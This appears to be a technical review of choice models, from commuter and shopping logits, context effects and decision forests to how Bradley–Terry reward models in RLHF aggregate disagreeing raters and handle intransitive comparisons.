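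They also analysed 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco area. A test of the pairwise model against the logit rejected the constant ratio rule; if the rule held, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in ten million times. The pairwise model also predicted held-out trips better than mixed logit did. But the available options differed from person to person, and commuters who could not choose a car probably differed from other commuters in many ways. The results may therefore reflect differences between the people who had each set of options, rather than the effect of the options on their choices.

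### DeepHalo and the order of interaction

Context effects might involve more than one rival at a time. A train may look attractive only when both a faster, dearer option and a slower, cheaper one are there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, split the score into parts:

Vᵢ(S) = vᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢ(j) + Σⱼₖ vᵢ(j, k) + …

The first part depends only on option i, the second adds the influence of each rival, and the third adds the joint effect of each pair of rivals beyond their separate effects. DeepHalo is a neural network that computes these parts in layers. Each layer averages a summary of all the options, multiplies it by quantities computed from option i's attributes, and adds the product to what the previous layers have computed for option i. In the basic design, one layer allows single rivals to matter, two layers allow pairs, and so on, so a two-layer network excludes the effects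 of larger combinations.

That control is hard to get in other ways. On the San Francisco shopping trips, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network and then removed every interaction above pairs of rivals. The resulting model gave the chosen option a typical probability (the geometric mean over all trips) of 20.1%. DeepHalo, trained from the start with the same limit, reached 21.6%, and removing the limit did not change that figure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple interactions can capture human choice, but that is a lot to infer from one fairly small data set.

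On held-out commutes, where the models were given only the available ways of travelling, the typical probability they assigned to the one chosen was 39% for a logit, 44% for a pairwise model and 45% for DeepHalo. On shopping trips it was 18%, 21% and 22%. Most of the gain came from moving from the logit to the pairwise model. The test sets had only about 500 commutes and 300 shopping trips, so DeepHalo's extra percentage point could be luck.

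Larger data sets with attributes allow a comparison with RUMnet, a neural network that keeps to random utility.

| Data | Linear logit | RUMnet | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | 42% | 51% | 53% |
| Hotel bookings on Expedia | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

In London, most of the improvement over the linear logit did not require context effects and presumably came from curved utilities and differences in taste. For the hotels, context effects accounted for about half of the improvement.

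To show how a researcher can interpret DeepHalo's output, Zhang and colleagues also fitted it to hypothetical market shares for four soft drinks, taken from a 1985 marketing paper by Batsell and Polking. In the example, half of all customers want a cola, and nearly everybody takes Pepsi over Coke. In the fitted model, Pepsi's presence lowers Coke's score relative to 7-Up and Sprite. This describes the shares accurately, but customers with fixed rankings would produce the same shares without Pepsi changing anyone's opinion of Coke. A context term in a model of a group's choices can therefore reflect differences between people.

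### Decision forests

In *Decision Forest*, Chen and Mišić (2019) represent each type of customer with a decision tree instead of scoring products. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about which products are available, ending in a purchase. The model is a collection of these trees, with a share of customers assigned to each.

Their example is the best-known version of the magazine experiment that Frederick and colleagues failed to repeat. Of 100 MIT students, 68 chose a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59, and 32 chose print and web for $125. When the list also included print alone for $125, nobody took it, but 84 students chose print and web. Three trees reproduce both results. Sixteen students always take the web subscription, 32 always take print and web, and the other 52 take print and web if print alone is on the list and the web subscription if it isn't.

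Chen and Mišić prove that forests can represent any pattern of choice, including those that break regularity. They also prove that for any record of M different assortments, some forest of trees with 2M end points fits it perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. On held-out grocery sales, the forests predicted significantly better than a logit, a logit with several customer types, a pairwise context model and a model that allows any distribution of rankings, which covers all of random utility. The result suggests that grocery sales depart from random utility, though some of the departure may come from differences between shops' customers, since shops choose their own assortments.

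This freedom makes the trees hard to interpret. A second forest fits the magazine data just as well, with 68 students who switch to the combination when print alone appears, 16 who switch away from it, and 16 who always take it. In this forest 84 students change their choice, compared with 52 in the first, and no further data on the same two lists could show which forest is right. The questions in the trees also refer to products by name, so a forest cannot predict how students would respond to a new magazine or a lower price.

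### Losing the welfare measures

Many people who use choice models need a value in dollars, such as the benefit of a bus line, and this is easy to calculate with the logit. The expected utility of a person's best option is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Dividing a change in this expected utility by the weight on a dollar converts the change to dollars. In the trip example, the exponentials sum to 0.0844 with the bus and 0.0476 without it, so closing the line costs the average commuter ln(0.0844/0.0476)/0.4, or $1.44 a trip.

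The same calculation goes wrong when the weights depend on the menu. In the linear context logit, adding the $20 taxi raises the sum of exponentials from 0.0844 to 0.1140. Dividing the change in the sum's logarithm by the old weight on price gives the taxi a value of 75 cents a trip for the average commuter, and dividing by the new weight gives 94 cents. Yet only three commuters in a thousand take the taxi, and an ordinary logit gives it a value of a fifth of a cent. Adding the taxi also raises the value of time from $7.50 an hour to about $9.40.

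Hess and colleagues consider such measures impossible for regret models and for context effects, except when there are only two options. They would use regret models to forecast only situations close to the present one. They rule out forecasting for decoys and other context effects, because nobody can forecast the context. That seems too strict for a shop, which decides what goes on its own shelves, but fair for a planner who must guess what options a commuter will have in ten years.

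They also argue that much of the behaviour people cite against random utility is consistent with it. A model can account for shoppers who flock to a chocolate when its price drops to zero by including a yes-or-no attribute for "free", for drivers who resent tolls more than fuel costs by weighting the two separately, and for people who cling to their present situation by adding a constant for it. Yet a model consistent with random utility can't always be used to forecast. For example, a planner can't apply a bias towards the present situation to a future in which people's "present situation" is unknown.

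Two routes that share most of their length pose the same problem as the red and blue buses. Transport planners often handle this by lowering each route's score according to its overlap with the others. Hess and colleagues note that a route's score then depends on the other routes on offer, so the model can produce preference reversals that random utility rules out.

Hess and colleagues argue that a model can predict well without representing how people decide, so random utility is worth keeping as an approximation because of what it lets analysts calculate. One objection is that the resulting dollar values may be wrong. If a decoy really makes people value an option more, a logit can value that option only by ignoring the decoy. An analyst who uses a context model must instead decide which menu leads people to choose what they want, and choice data can't settle that question.

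### Better fit or a usable forecast

The models differ greatly in what they need from the data. The table takes ten options with two attributes each.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Can it score a new option? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 2 | Yes |
| Random regret | 2 | Yes |
| Linear context logit | 6 | Yes |
| Pairwise context model | 89 | No |
| Unrestricted logit | 4,097 | No |

DeepHalo can score a new option when it works from attributes, but it needs far more data than the first three models. A planner forecasting ridership on a new line needs a model that uses attributes. For her, the evidence favours starting with curves and mixed logit, which supplied most of the gain in London and improved the ranking of the Expedia hotels more than context terms did. A grocer rearranging 30 familiar wines has less need of attributes or welfare measures. If she has sales from many different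 assortments, a pairwise model or a forest may be worthwhile, though the wine records suggest gains of a point or two from decoys.

Researchers have mostly tested these models on held-out choices from the same records they used for fitting. This rewards models for describing choices from existing menus, but the random forests in the hospital study lost much of that advantage when the menu changed. The hospital closures would also be a good test of regret and context models, since each closure removed an option for everyone on a known date.

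## Human comparisons used to train AI systems

Developers of AI chatbots use choice models to learn which answers people prefer. A rater sees a question and two answers that the system has written, and picks the better one. From many thousands of these picks, the developer estimates a reward, a score for any answer the system might write, and then trains the system to write answers that score highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

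### From a choice to a score

The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the logit formula for two options, with the reward in place of V. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it as economists do, by adding an independent Gumbel term to each reward. If one answer has a reward of 1.2 and the other 0.4, the formula predicts that 69% of raters will pick the first. Developers estimate the rewards by maximum likelihood, as with the commuters' weights.

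During training, developers usually penalise the system for straying from its original behaviour. Under the penalty that Zeng and colleagues analyse, the optimal system multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers were equally likely beforehand and their rewards differ by 0.8, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.2 times as likely as the other when c is 1, and about 3,000 times as likely when c is 0.1. Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects when c is small.

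### Weights on learned features

An answer has no fare or travel time to serve as attributes, so a language model turns the question and answer into a list of several thousand numbers, called features, most of which have no obvious meaning. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features. They call this assumption standard in theoretical analyses of RLHF and point out that it requires utility to be linear in the features, not in the answer's raw attributes.

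Assuming that utility is linear in features is much weaker than assuming that every extra unit of an attribute counts the same, because a feature can be a curved function of an attribute, such as one that peaks at medium-length answers. With several thousand features, a linear formula can generally reproduce any utilities one rater has for a thousand answers.

Many different sets of weights fit the same choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. She probably wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and a standard Bradley–Terry model treats both as equally plausible reasons. The researchers had a language model name ten dimensions on which films differ, such as emotional depth, and ten for moral dilemmas. In experiments with 449 and 450 people, a model with weights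 restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random dimensions.

However rich the features are, a model with one set of weights gives an answer the same reward for every rater.

### One score for raters who disagree

Suppose a chatbot can end its answers with a joke, and raters compare the same answer with and without one.

| Raters | Share | Utility of the joke | Pick the answer with the joke |
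|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly amused | 70% | +1 | 73% |
| Strongly annoyed | 30% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Everyone, fitted with one score | 100% | +0.055 | 51.4% |

The joke's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, but its reward is slightly positive because it wins a small majority of picks. Training raises the odds of a joke by 6% when c is 1, but multiplies them by about 245 when c is 0.01.

The reward also fails to distinguish a joke that divides raters from one that leaves them indifferent. Asking each rater the same question twice could reveal the difference. If the random terms are redrawn each time, the raters in the table would repeat their answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters. But developers commonly pool single picks without recording who made them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no improvement in the estimation method can recover the distinction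 from such data. Some of the disagreement may not reflect taste, since raters with no preference still have to choose.

The joke example adapts one in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which also explains the error. If the features of the two answers differ by normally distributed amounts, the single set of weights is proportional to a weighted average of the raters' own weights. Each rater counts in proportion to their average P(1 − P), where P is their chance of picking the first answer. That product is 0.24 for a rater who is 60% likely to pick it and 0.01 for one who is 99% likely. By the paper's formula, a rater's influence levels off as their feelings grow stronger, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the raters with the strongest feelings. Someone whose utilities for two answers typically differ by 5 has about 1.8 times the influence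 of someone whose utilities typically differ by 1.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses the weights that correctly predict as many individual choices as possible, ignoring how confident each prediction is. They prove that it ranks answers by average utility if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a mixed logit with normally distributed weights. To test it, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 real people, using each person's replies to about 500 survey questions, and judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted a linear utility to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. The standard fit disagreed with that average on roughly 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on less than 8%. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, where 90° would mean no relation.

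These simulated raters were built to follow a linear utility with logit noise, so the test measures the error caused by averaging, not how well the formula describes real raters. The sign estimator also wouldn't help with the joke, because the tastes in that example aren't symmetric. Most picks are for the joke, so a method that maximises agreement with the picks would rank it higher too.

Average utility is also a debatable target. A logit measures utility relative to noise, so a rater with a utility of −5 may either hate jokes or just answer more consistently than the others.

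### Rewards that depend on which answers raters compare

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already described the general problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*, first posted in 2023. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They proved that when there is hidden context, the standard fit ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer wins on average against the others.

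An answer can be preferred to each alternative in most direct comparisons and still not get the highest reward. Suppose A beats B in 60% of picks, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. On average B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so if raters see all three pairs equally often, B gets the highest reward. If the developer leaves C out, A gets it instead. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses shares like these and explains them by what raters notice. C might contain an obvious mistake that B avoids, while A's advantages are harder to spot. Raters with different fixed rankings could produce the same shares, so the shares don't rule out random utility.

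*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same reversal in systems trained on synthetic preferences. With two answers, the system almost always gave the one the majority preferred. When the data included a third answer, it switched almost entirely to the other of the original two. According to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, when data don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it gives the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. The reward therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer chose.

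### Are the comparisons transitive?

Xing looked for departures from a single score in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the 57,477 contests, and any pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must sum to zero. In the example with A, B and C, they sum to 2.0: 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. Xing calculated that even the best-fitting scores leave 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Chance alone would be expected to leave 2.5%, and would leave at least 4.2% less than once in a hundred tries.

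A single score per model is therefore only slightly wrong. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates the loss at about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly the loss from predicting 50% when the true share is 52%. Xing calls the misfit "cyclic", though it doesn't require anyone to have circular preferences. In the example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Combining votes from many people and questions can also produce such a misfit without any inconsistency, as Si found with the snacks. For example, one model may write better code and another better poems.

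Some developers replace human raters with AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often three of these judges gave circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when comparing long answers to questions. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, while a judge choosing by coin toss would be circular at least 25% of the time. These figures are a poor guide to how human raters behave.

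### Models without a single score

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to Bradley–Terry that allows cyclic preferences. In the simplest version, each answer gets a reward and a position on a circle, and the term depends on the angle between two answers' positions. Three answers with equal rewards, spaced evenly around the circle, can then form a loop in which each beats the next 70% of the time. No random-utility model can produce these percentages, which are the same as in the car, train and bus example.

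They trained this model and the alternatives on the same comparisons, starting from two language models of different sizes, and tested whether each could pick the best of four answers.

| Reward model | Correct, smaller language model | Correct, larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Circle only | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Reward and circle | 57.6% | 71.0% |

For the last two rows, the table gives the better of two versions. The gains are small, and design details affect the score almost as much. With the larger language model, removing a constraint from the version that scored 70.7% raised its score to 71.3%. The test is also poorly suited to detecting circular preferences, because most of its questions have one answer that is objectively better than the others. A model with extra terms may do better on it simply because it is more flexible.

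### What raters notice

In Wu's (2026) *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 online raters chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one the rater had chosen. Raters didn't report 91% of these swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. They may still have had preferences, since some may have forgotten the wording or not bothered to object. Some raters who hadn't reported any swaps described them in the questionnaire afterwards.

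If raters' errors are random, they do limited harm to the ranking of answers. Flipping 30% of picks at random reduces a 73% majority to 59%, so the better answer still wins, but the estimated difference in reward shrinks. Wu found this pattern when training reward models on data with some of the picks flipped. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the picks flipped, although its reward differences had already halved with 16% flipped.

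Errors in human comparisons don't cancel out when they favour one kind of answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and rater training changed which behaviour people said they preferred in multi-step tasks, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. A developer who sees only the choices would mistake this for a change in taste.

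### What pairs cannot show

Pairwise comparisons can show that the logit model is wrong, as the Arena votes did, and sometimes that no random-utility model fits. But testing the constant ratio rule or regularity directly requires choices among three or more options.

Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C. If half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, nobody would pick B from all three. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, nobody would pick A. Both cases produce the same pairwise data, so Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences, and that developers need rankings of three or more answers to identify it.

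Developers who collect such rankings often analyse them with the Plackett–Luce model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the model treats first place as a logit choice from all the answers, second place as a logit choice from the rest, and so on. This assumes the constant ratio rule, so near-identical answers cause the same problem as the red and blue buses. If two of three drafts are near-copies and first places split 25%, 25% and 50%, the model gives the third draft a reward 0.69 higher than either copy, whereas pairwise comparisons would have shown a tie.

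*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a way to check for menu effects in AI judges. The judge sees answers A and B together with C, then A and B together with D, and the researcher records whether its ranking of A and B reverses. The same design would work with human raters, and adding a group who saw only A and B would also test regularity.
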